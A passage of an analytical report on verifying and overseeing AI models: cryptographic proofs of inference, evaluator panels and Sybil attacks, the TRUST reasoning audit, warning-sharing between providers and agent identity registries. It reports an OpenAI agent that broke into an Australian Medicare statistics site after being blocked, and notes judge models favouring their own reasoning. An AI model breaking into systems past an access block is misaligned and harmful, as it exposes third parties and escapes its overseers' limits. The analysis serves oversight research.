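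1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model and records the intermediate values.
3. It turns the run into equations between polynomials that hold only if every calculation was right.
4. The checker tests the equations at random points, and the provider masks its replies with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

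A few random points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If a cheating provider's equation has degree one million and the checker picks a random point from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, the false equation has at most about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of passing.

Some parts of a language model fit this scheme badly. One is softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies such proofs to training, reports that softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time in four models with one to two billion parameters.

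The checker relies on the mathematics and the software that implements it, so it doesn't need to trust a chip manufacturer, a cloud company or a majority of servers. A provider could attach a proof to an answer, and a customer could use it to confirm that the answer came from the model the evaluator tested, even if someone had stolen every attestation key at Intel and AMD.

To produce a zero-knowledge proof of this kind, the provider has to run the model on each question, so it sees all the questions in plain text. The proof therefore protects only the weights, whereas an enclave can protect both the weights and the questions.

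### What a proof costs

Early in 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Newer systems need considerably less. *Sable* (November 2026) compares provers by the time they take per parameter and per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The last row of the table is an estimate for a run without a proof, calculated from the speed of Qwen3-8B on an unprotected GPU in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

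| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | A large mixture-of-experts model | 0.56, counting only the parameters in use | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| No proof | Qwen3-8B | About 0.011 | Not applicable |

On these figures, proving a run with Sable takes very roughly 50 times as long as the run itself. The comparison mixes different models and chips, and *Sable* attributes part of its lead over zkLLM to a faster GPU, but the estimate is still far below 10,000 times.

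At Sable's rate, proving a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 of the evaluator's questions would take four to seven hours on one GPU, assuming 1,000 tokens each for question and answer. A regulator could reasonably ask for that before a major decision. But few providers would accept a 50-fold increase in the cost of every customer's answer, and a well-configured enclave adds only a few per cent.

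Without a suitable GPU, proving takes much longer. Using 32 processor threads, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. Memory is another limit. In *NanoZK* (2026), an older tool called EZKL ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine with quite small networks. NanoZK avoids this by proving each part of a layer separately, and each proof is under 4 kilobytes, though its tests also used small layers.

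Proofs about training take even longer. *zkLLMPoT* took 15.7 seconds for a 512-token sample with a model of 0.125 billion parameters, and 130.6 seconds with one of 13 billion. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the larger model.

A faster method checks only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. The paper's protocol committed to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then revealed the values along one path through the network for the client to check. But the revealed values include some of the model's weights, and checking one path can miss an error elsewhere.

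A regulator should also ask whether a proof covers the same version of the model that customers use. According to *Sable*, zkLLM's proof covers a slightly different calculation, because zkLLM replaces some of the model's functions with approximations. Sable specifies every rounding step exactly.

### Agreement when some members lie

The regulator could appoint a panel of evaluators to decide by vote whether an answer is dangerous, because nobody has an equation for this and a referee cannot settle it by recomputing a single step. If nobody is in charge of the panel, its members have to exchange votes with each other, and a dishonest member can tell different colleagues different things.

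In a panel of three, one liar can prevent agreement. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she votes to pass the model and tells Carol that she votes to fail it. When Bob and Carol compare notes, Bob can't tell whether Alice lied to one of them or Carol is misreporting what Alice said. If Dave joins, the three honest members can compare what Alice told each of them and adopt the majority version. Leslie Lamport and others showed around 1980 that, without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones. It therefore takes four members to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two.

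Digital signatures help because Carol can show Bob the vote that Alice signed. But the same minimum applies again if messages can be delayed indefinitely. A panel of n members can't wait for f members who may never reply, so it has to decide on n − f replies. Up to f of those may be lies, and the honest replies outnumber them only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

The rule ensures that the honest members all record the same verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. If seven honest evaluators all overlook a dangerous ability, they will agree that the model is safe. Refereed delegation needs only one honest server because the referee can determine which server is right. A panel has no such referee, so most of its members have to be both honest and correct.

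### One actor with many accounts

Any rule that counts members fails if one actor can join many times under different names. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Suppose seven honest evaluators hold a vote that anyone can join and that requires a two-thirds majority. A provider that registers four fake evaluators controls more than a third of the 11 votes and can block any verdict. With 14 fakes, it has two-thirds of the 21 votes and can approve its own model.

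One defence is to make voters put down a deposit, or stake, and to count votes in proportion to it. Splitting $1 million among ten accounts then gains an attacker nothing. But anyone rich enough can still control the vote. If the honest evaluators have staked $10 million in total, a provider needs to stake $20 million for a two-thirds majority, and gets the money back unless someone proves misconduct. A provider might consider that worthwhile to keep a leading model on sale.

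The alternative is admission control, in which someone checks who the members are, as California will do with its registry of AI auditors. An attacker would then need 14 real organisations rather than 14 accounts. But the registrar becomes a central authority. It also has to check who owns each evaluator as well as whether it exists, since one investor could control several that look separate.

### How TRUST divides an audit

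*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit AI without a central authority, using stakes, voting and a blockchain. The audit examines the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The paper gives the example of two models that calculate the stroke risk of a 58-year-old man. Both arrive at the correct score of 2, so an auditor who looked only at the score would pass both. One model applies all eight scoring rules to his medical notes. The other compares his weight with an age limit, leaves out a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a blood test even though the notes state it outright.

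Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so even a flawless explanation is incomplete evidence.

TRUST first splits the reasoning into small parts on five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. If the goal is to integrate x²eˣ, the strategy is to integrate by parts twice, and the tactics are the choices of how to split the expression each time. The steps apply the formula, and the operations carry out the final calculations, which a program can check by differentiating the answer. The system records which parts depend on others, so that a mistake in one also counts against the parts built on it.

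Each part then goes to one of three kinds of auditor. The table gives the error rates and prices that the 2026 paper uses.

| Auditor | Mainly checks | Error rate | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Calculations and code | 0% | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| Language model | Ordinary reasoning steps | About 5% | $0.01 to $0.10 |
| Human expert | Strategies and difficult steps | About 30% | $1 to $10 |

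A lottery picks several auditors of the right kind for each part, with better odds for those who have staked more. Each auditor sees only its own part and a little context, which makes it harder to copy the provider's full reasoning. Each auditor first submits a hash of its vote combined with a random number, and reveals both only after the deadline, so nobody can copy an earlier vote. The part passes if the auditors who approve it hold at least 66% of the panel's stake. A larger stake therefore gives an auditor both a better chance of being picked and a heavier vote.

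According to the abstract, this guarantees correct results even if 30% of participants are dishonest, but one of the paper's own examples undermines the claim. In that example, five human experts vote on a part, and at least four must be right. 10% of the experts are dishonest, and the honest ones err 30% of the time. The paper gives the panel's chance of success as 84.7%. By its formula, each vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of at least four correct votes is only about 39%. Human panels would handle just 5% to 10% of the parts, but these include the most difficult ones.

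### Rewards for agreeing with the panel

TRUST pays auditors for correct votes and fines them for some of their incorrect ones. In the paper's example, a correct vote earns 6 units, and an incorrect vote has a 20% to 50% chance of costing 8 units, depending on the auditor's reputation. If that chance is 50%, an honest expert who is wrong 30% of the time earns an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per part, while a saboteur who always votes incorrectly loses an average of 4.

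In these sums, a vote is "correct" if it agrees with the panel, so they give only limited assurance that auditors will vote honestly. Suppose an expert spots a subtle flaw and thinks there is an 80% chance that the others will miss it. Voting honestly earns 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 8 = −2 units on average, while voting as if there were no flaw earns 4. The expert therefore has a financial reason not to report the flaw, although the regulator most needs to hear from auditors who notice what others miss.

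Auditors may also earn more by approving every step without reading it. An earlier paper also called *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of correct reasoning steps at 70% to 85%. If the share is 80% and the panel judges every step correctly, an auditor who approves everything earns 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4 units, one more than the honest expert. This auditor would also have a better reputation, since it agrees with the panel 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the expert.

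The 2025 paper acknowledges the problem and suggests planting parts with known errors to expose auditors who approve everything. This would probably catch lazy auditors if there were enough planted errors and auditors couldn't tell which errors were planted. It would help the expert with an unpopular opinion less, because the flaw that the expert found isn't one of the planted errors.

### What the experiments found

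The main experiment, from the 2025 paper, used 200 examples of reasoning with known errors. TRUST judged 72.4% of them correctly, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models and 67.7% for the best single model. TRUST's lead over majority voting was seven or eight examples, which could easily be due to chance. The best single model was wrong in 32% of cases, far more than the 5% that the 2026 paper assumes for language models.

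The researchers then flipped some of the votes to imitate dishonest auditors. With 20% of votes flipped, TRUST scored 63.4% and majority voting 61.4%. By the paper's own figures, TRUST's lead shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0, although the text describes it as growing with corruption. A real attacker would concentrate on the few steps that decide the result.

In a test of bias, the model GPT-OSS-20B, working alone, approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than another model's. TRUST removed this favouritism but judged only 34.1% of cases correctly, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B alone. If each verdict was a simple pass or fail, random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

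The human study was more encouraging but very small, with fifteen doctoral students in computer science checking solutions to ten school-level maths problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TRUST scored 0.89 and a panel of humans alone scored 0.77. This task is also very different from judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The 2026 paper adds a test in which AI agents needed the network's approval before sensitive actions, such as deleting files or transferring money. The rate of harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the approval step added a delay of about a third of a second. This is a large improvement, but the comparison was with unsupervised agents, so a single competent monitor might have achieved the same result.

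### What remains central

Someone also still has to control several functions in TRUST, most importantly the software that splits up the reasoning and decides who checks each part. In the human study, TRUST's score fell from 0.89 to 0.40 when the researchers cut the text at random or into fixed lengths. A biased or faulty splitter could separate two statements that contradict each other, and every auditor might then approve its own part. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that TRUST may miss errors that span several parts.

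Someone must also write the planted errors, keep them secret and know the right answers. Someone must verify the credentials of human experts. The provider supplies the reasoning, so without a proof or attestation it could submit a cleaned-up version.

Participants can change the rules by a vote weighted by stake. Huang and colleagues worry that rich participants could come to dominate, so they propose capping each participant's stake. But a rich participant can evade the cap by splitting its money among many accounts, which is the Sybil attack that stakes are meant to prevent. Enforcing the cap therefore requires an authority that knows who controls each account.

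Spreading the votes still prevents any single auditor from quietly changing a verdict, and a public record makes the votes easier to examine later. But the regulator would depend on whoever runs the splitter, plants the errors and checks identities, much as it would depend on a broker.

### When auditors share a mistake

The mathematics behind TRUST assumes that auditors make their mistakes independently, and so does most of the case for asking several parties. Suppose each of five honest auditors is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong together is

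10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Now suppose that half of each auditor's errors come from a shared fault, such as a misleading test that all five use. The fault makes all five wrong at once 5% of the time. The rest of the time, each is wrong independently with a probability of about 5.3%, which keeps each auditor's overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong in about 5.1% of cases, almost six times as often as when all errors are independent.

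| Number of auditors | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 21 | About 0.0001% | 5.0% |

When auditors share a fault, going from 5 auditors to 21 barely helps, because the 5% remains however many there are. A regulator with money for more auditors would do better to spend it on different tests and methods. The ten-provider calculation for central brokers showed the same effect when evaluators shared tools or contractors.

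Language models acting as judges are likely to share mistakes, since many of them learn from similar data. Huang and colleagues cite known tendencies to prefer longer answers and answers from the judge's own family of models. They also cite Shi and colleagues (2025), who studied how the order of the answers affects the verdict. If every judge on a panel prefers longer answers, a padded answer will mislead them all.

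In the 2025 experiment, the five named model auditors were right between 52.1% and 67.7% of the time when working alone. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the five should have been right about 74% of the time. The actual majority vote scored 68.7%, only one percentage point above the best model, so voting added little protection. This comparison is uncertain because the experiment used only 200 examples and a sixth model in the paper's results may also have voted. But the shortfall is what one would expect if the models often made the same mistakes.

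Huang and colleagues recognise that several language models may make the same errors, and they suggest using auditors from different model families. This should help counter a model's preference for its own family, but it will do less to prevent errors that come from similar training data or from instructions that all the auditors receive.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove a shared fault either. A cautious regulator could hold back a model if any one of five auditors objects. If each auditor misses a serious flaw 10% of the time, the flaw would get past all five once in 100,000 cases if their errors were independent, but about 5% of the time if half their errors were shared. The rule also causes many false alarms. If each auditor independently objects to 10% of safe models, the panel will hold back 41% of safe models. In the 2025 experiment, requiring a unanimous vote gave the correct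 result in only 45.6% of cases, well below the figure for majority voting.

Before relying on a panel of evaluators, a regulator could measure how much their errors overlap by giving them all the same models with deliberately planted flaws. Suppose two evaluators each miss 10 flaws out of 100. They should both miss about one flaw if their errors are independent, and about five if half of their errors are shared. A hundred flaws would give only a rough estimate, and the test can't cover kinds of flaws that the people planting them also overlook.

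## Sharing warnings between AI providers

Evaluators do much of their work before a model's release, and afterwards the provider relies on its monitors. A monitor sees only its own provider's traffic, so when someone spreads misuse over several accounts or services, each provider sees only part of it. Other providers' warnings could supply some of the rest. They could cover:

- flaws, such as a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards
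- incidents, meaning events that have already caused harm or broken a rule
- abusive accounts, identified by e-mail address, phone number or payment details
- attack patterns, the signs by which a monitor can recognise an attack whoever is behind it.

Providers can usually describe a flaw, an incident or an attack pattern without naming a customer, but sharing a list of abusive accounts means naming people, some of whom will be innocent.

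### Three ways to pass on a warning

Providers can send their warnings to a central clearinghouse, exchange them directly, or use private matching, which reveals only the entries that two lists have in common.

| | Clearinghouse | Direct exchange | Private matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links among six providers | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Who sees a provider's full list | The clearinghouse, and usually every member | Every provider that receives it | Nobody else |
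| Best suited to | Flaws and attack patterns | Urgent incidents | Abusive accounts |
| Main weakness | A break-in can expose every unrepaired flaw | A provider can leave out a rival | It can't warn anyone of a flaw they haven't already found |

A clearinghouse also makes corrections easier, because a provider that withdraws a warning has to tell only one body. Under direct exchange, it has to tell five other providers and hope they all act on it.

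### Reporting a flaw once

Outside researchers find many of the flaws in AI models, and a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate across organisations.

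The eight include channels at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. A researcher who wants all three to know about a flaw therefore has to tell each one. By the survey's count, their security forms have 17 or 18 required fields in total, and each company asks for different information.

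FLARE-AI is also the name of the open-source form that the researchers built to replace this repetition. It has six required fields and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and stops there, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, it produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the form suggests recipients based on the model named in the report.

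FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the reports by default, so an attacker who broke into it would not find a collection of unfixed flaws. Longpre and colleagues still list the concentration of flaw information as a risk, along with abuse of the reporting system. They also expect automatic processing of the reports to be easier for large companies than for small ones.

The researchers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Several recipients have promised to connect their systems. Nobody has measured whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Sending a report to 20 companies will take little more effort than sending it to one, so companies may receive more reports that don't concern them.

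### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023, already runs something close to a clearinghouse. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement after working out its scope with their lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

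The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the main rules. Members may share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

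The recipient may use the information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving monitors, designing evaluations and repairing its own systems. For example, if Google told other providers that a new model was unusually good at hacking, OpenAI could use the warning to improve its tests but not to plan a competing product.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures. Its category of threats includes "potential threat actors", which could cover abusive accounts, but its public descriptions don't say whether members exchange customers' details.

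The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check how the rules work in practice or how the Forum would enforce them, if at all. A member that used a rival's warning to plan a product would probably leave little trace.

In April 2026, news reports said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs of adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a model on a rival's answers without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* relies partly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The companies argue that copies may lack the original's safeguards. Copies are also cheaper competitors, so this sharing protects the members' revenue too, and a regulator can't assume that everything they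 share is mainly about public safety.

The Forum also has few members. They do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so members can no longer see an attacker who moves to one of those companies' models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies and is exploring how to share with governments.

### Matching lists without revealing them

Two providers may want to compare lists of abusive accounts without showing each other the names. Hashing the e-mail addresses before exchanging them gives little protection, because they are as easy to guess as hashed scores in a transparency log. If provider A sent its hashes to provider B, an employee of B could use a single graphics card to test a billion addresses from old data leaks against them in seconds. Hashed phone numbers are no safer, since there are only ten billion combinations of ten digits.

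The random number that protects a logged score doesn't help here. Both providers would need to use the same number for their hashes to match, so B could include it in its guesses.

Private set intersection avoids the problem by giving each provider a secret key that the other never learns. One common version works like this:

1. Both providers use the same public method to turn each address into a large number, h.
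2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, and B raises each of its numbers to a secret power, b. They divide the results by an agreed prime number, keep only the remainders, and exchange them.
3. Each provider applies its own key to the values it received and sends them back in the same order.
4. Each provider now has both lists under both keys, and looks for values that appear in both.

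The matching works because the keys can be applied in either order with the same result: (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. As a small example, take h = 4, a = 3, b = 5 and the prime 23. A computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and B computes 18⁵, which leaves 3. If B also has the address, it computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and A computes 12³ = 1,728, which also leaves 3. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method, so that nobody can work out the key from the remainder.

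B can still hash a billion guesses, but it can't compare them with A's list until A's key has been applied to them, which only A can do. Each provider learns which of its own entries are also on the other's list, and how long that list is.

B can still cheat by adding guessed addresses to its own list before the exchange. Each match would reveal that A has flagged the person with that address. Limiting the length of the lists would restrict B to perhaps thousands of guesses instead of billions. The method also misses an abuser who registers with a different address at each provider, unless the providers match on something harder to change, such as a payment card.

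### A thousand false alarms

Even if the exchange is perfectly private, most of the entries may be wrong. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to abusers. Its monitor catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

- 100 × 0.9 = 90 true flags
- 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false flags.

Only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to abusers, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of innocent customers. If the provider blocks every flagged account, about 1,000 innocent people lose one service. If it adds the flagged accounts to a blocklist that other providers apply automatically, those people lose every service where they have an account.

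The damage grows when all the members contribute. The next table assumes that the same million people use six services, and that the providers' monitors are equally good and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Innocent people blocked at each service | Abusers blocked at each service |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider acts on its own flags | 1,000 | 90 |
| Everyone blocks anyone whom at least one provider flags | About 6,000 | Almost 100 |
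| Everyone blocks anyone whom at least two providers flag | About 15 | Almost 100 |

Compared with no sharing, the shared blocklist stops about ten more abusers at each service and blocks about 5,000 more innocent people. Requiring flags from two providers removes nearly all the false alarms. Private set intersection suits this rule well because it lets two providers compare their flagged accounts and learn only which people both have flagged.

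Real results would be worse than the last row suggests. An abuser who uses only two of the six services has an 81% chance of getting flags from both (0.9 × 0.9), and less if each monitor sees too little of the misuse to recognise it. Monitors may also wrongly flag the same person, such as a biologist who studies dangerous viruses and asks each provider's model about ordinary work. If 100 of the 1,000 innocent people at each service are researchers like this, the two-flag rule blocks more than 100 innocent people instead of 15.

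Human review before sharing would help with both problems. At ten minutes each, the 1,090 flagged accounts would take one reviewer about 180 hours, or four to five working weeks. A large provider can afford that, and it would take much less work than having every recipient review the same accounts. But the reviewers would need to look at the conversations, and customers may object to that too.

### The counter-terrorism hash database

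Social media companies have been sharing lists of harmful content for years. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit whose members are technology companies, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. When a member finds such an item, it can add its hash and a label describing the content. Other members can then look for copies on their own services.

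According to GIFCT, the database accepts two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture looks similar, so it can also find cropped or compressed versions. Plain hashing is safer here than for e-mail addresses because nobody can list and hash every possible video, but someone who has a copy of a video can still check whether it is in the database.

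The database held about 370,000 distinct items in 2022 (GIFCT, 2022), and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* reports 408,000. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, along with TikTok, Roblox and four others (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). AI providers therefore already have a link to this network, although members don't have to use the database.

Just Security reported early on that dozens of civil society organisations were worried about the database's lack of transparency. The database originally covered material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and many of the people GIFCT (2021) consulted thought this narrow scope reflected wider discrimination in counter-terrorism. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that wrongful removals fall most heavily on groups such as Muslims and speakers of minority languages.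 Such removals can also destroy evidence of crimes.

GIFCT responded by widening the database's scope. In 2019, after the mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, it added attackers' videos of their own violence, and later their manifestos. It also commissioned and published a human rights assessment with 47 recommendations. An outside research group has since reviewed the database's transparency and accuracy, and GIFCT planned to carry out the group's recommendations during 2025, according to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

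The most useful safeguard for AI providers is that adding a hash triggers no automatic action. Each member chooses which hashes to use, looks for matches, and applies its own rules to what it finds. Members can also dispute a hash, and the others can see the objection. This prevents one company's mistake from spreading to the other members, as long as they do their own checks.

The Global Network Initiative points out that small platforms may not have the staff to check matches. These platforms may simply remove whatever matches. Even careful reviewers can disagree, because whether a video glorifies an attack or reports on it is often a matter of opinion. In 2022, 65% of the hashes carried the label for glorifying terrorist attacks, while 2% carried the label for an imminent threat.

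The precedent fits sharing jailbreaks better than sharing warnings about accounts. A provider that receives a jailbreak prompt can try it on its own model, just as the recipient of a video can examine the video. If provider A tells provider B that it has flagged a customer, B has no evidence to examine unless A also sends the conversations.

### Appeals, privacy and competition law

A customer who loses access because of another company's warning may not know whom to complain to. GIFCT requires its members to be able to handle users' appeals, but a successful appeal to one member doesn't oblige the others to restore anything. For AI accounts, a fairer system would record which provider raised each flag and why, tell the customer, and delete the flag after a set time. If the original provider accepted an appeal, it would have to notify everyone who had received the flag. However, telling customers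 would also alert real abusers that someone had noticed them.

GIFCT avoids most privacy problems by sharing no user data and giving governments no access to its database. AI providers can't avoid sharing user data if they want to match accounts. Even with private set intersection, provider A learns from a match that its customer also uses provider B and has done something that B considers suspicious. In the European Union the providers would need a legal basis for processing this personal data. They would also have to decide what to do if the police asked for the list.

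Competition law in the United States and the European Union limits cooperation between rivals. An agreement by all providers to refuse the same customers could look like a group boycott, especially if one of those customers is a smaller AI company. Sharing signs of distillation comes close to this, because it targets competitors. Advance warning of what an unreleased model can do might also reveal a provider's product plans to its rivals.

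The providers reduce the first risk if each decides for itself how to respond to a warning, as GIFCT's members do. The limits on use in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement should help with the second. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with competition law, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they do.

### The Medicare portal

Even a well-designed exchange between providers does little for an outside organisation that an AI system has harmed. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the site blocked its access to some information. The agent read aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached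 patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the incident internally, during a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
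| 11 September | Staff saw the e-mail in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident |

OpenAI had started the review after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public inbox.

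A deputy to Albanese called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agency didn't know about this weakness and so couldn't repair it, and anyone else who found it in the 84 days before OpenAI's e-mail could have used it too. OpenAI knew about the incident for at least the last 29 of those days.

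A duty to notify would have shortened only part of the delay. European law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting many data breaches to regulators. If OpenAI had been required to send a brief notice within 72 hours of recording the incident, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Shortening the eight weeks before that would have required better monitoring by OpenAI, and the government was responsible for the slow response afterwards. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A clearinghouse could help by keeping a list of emergency contacts and confirming that a warning came from the provider.

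The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines for formal reports should leave time for thorough analysis, because hasty reports are unreliable. It also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting, so that companies don't hold back information for fear of regulators. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies leaving the victim uninformed during the analysis. The provider could send a short warning as soon as it has good reason to suspect a break-in, and a full report later.

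Governments have begun to discuss shared reporting. In October Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot in which countries would exchange lessons from AI failures and near misses, as they do in aviation. The pilot would build on a call for control of advanced AI that 30 countries had signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Neither China nor the United States, where all six members of the Frontier Model Forum have their headquarters or parent company, had signed the call.

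On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among seven companies that joined a French-led call for better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no timetable or penalties. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, which could set a deadline for telling victims. Until a law does, a provider that finds a similar break-in can often decide how long to wait before telling the victim.

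## Identifying and monitoring agents across organisations

Services Australia learned from OpenAI's e-mail both that an agent had broken into the Medicare site and whose agent it was. If the agency had noticed the agent without OpenAI's help, it would still have needed a way to find out who ran it.

Companies need the same information in ordinary business. Suppose an employee of company A asks the company's purchasing agent to order 50 chairs. The agent runs on a model from provider B. It picks a supplier, company C, and calls C's ordering tool over the internet. C's monitor has to decide whether to accept the order, although it has never encountered this agent and has access only to the request.

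### What company C needs to know

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that can each count as an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent's configuration (its system prompt, tools and credentials), the copy running on a particular machine, and the authority that a person or company has given it. No single party can vouch for all four.

| What C wants to know | Who can vouch for it | What could still be wrong |
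|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | A, by signing the request | Someone may have stolen A's key |
| Which running copy sent the request? | A or its cloud company, with a short-lived certificate | The right copy may be following bad instructions |
| Which model does it use? | B, for the requests it answered | B can't see which of its answers led to the order |
| Which system prompt and tools does it have? | A | A's computer may report a set-up it isn't running |
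| What may it do? | A for what the employee authorised, C for what its own rules allow | The order may exceed what the employee asked for |

B can confirm that A's account used a certain model at noon, but not that this model placed the orders, because A might use it for easy jobs and a cheaper one for placing orders. C could rule this out only if A ran the agent in a secure enclave that attested to the model, or if B signed its answers and the agent passed the signatures on to C.

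Many companies can't yet answer even the simplest of these questions about their own agents. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If ten of A's agents share a key, C cannot tell which one ordered the chairs, or block it without blocking the other nine.

Otsuka and colleagues also assessed ten standards, laws and guidance documents, and rated only one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, as ready for production. It covers short-lived certificates for running programs. C could use these certificates to identify which program sent the request, but not to determine what that program is allowed to do. In April 2026, a more ambitious draft for authenticating agents still had no security analysis, only the placeholder "TODO Security".

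### Three ways to publish a description

A's agent has to find C's ordering tool, and C may want to look up A's agent. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems for this.

The MCP Registry is a central list of tools that agents can connect to through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is also central, but covers only one company's agents. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each organisation describes its own agent in a file called an Agent Card, which it publishes at a standard address on its website. AGNTCY and NANDA use many directories that can refer to each other.

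| System | Design | What supports an entry | How a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Central | A GitHub login and, for names based on a web domain, proof of control over the domain | Apps see it when they refresh their copies |
| Entra Agent ID | Central within one company | The company's Microsoft accounts and policies | Microsoft's platform updates the directory |
| A2A Agent Cards | Self-published | The website's own certificate | Others see it when they next fetch the file |
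| AGNTCY | Several linked directories | The publisher's signature and a hash of the record | The changed record gets a new hash |
| NANDA | Several linked indexes | Claims signed by recognised issuers | A status list cancels old claims, by design in under a second |

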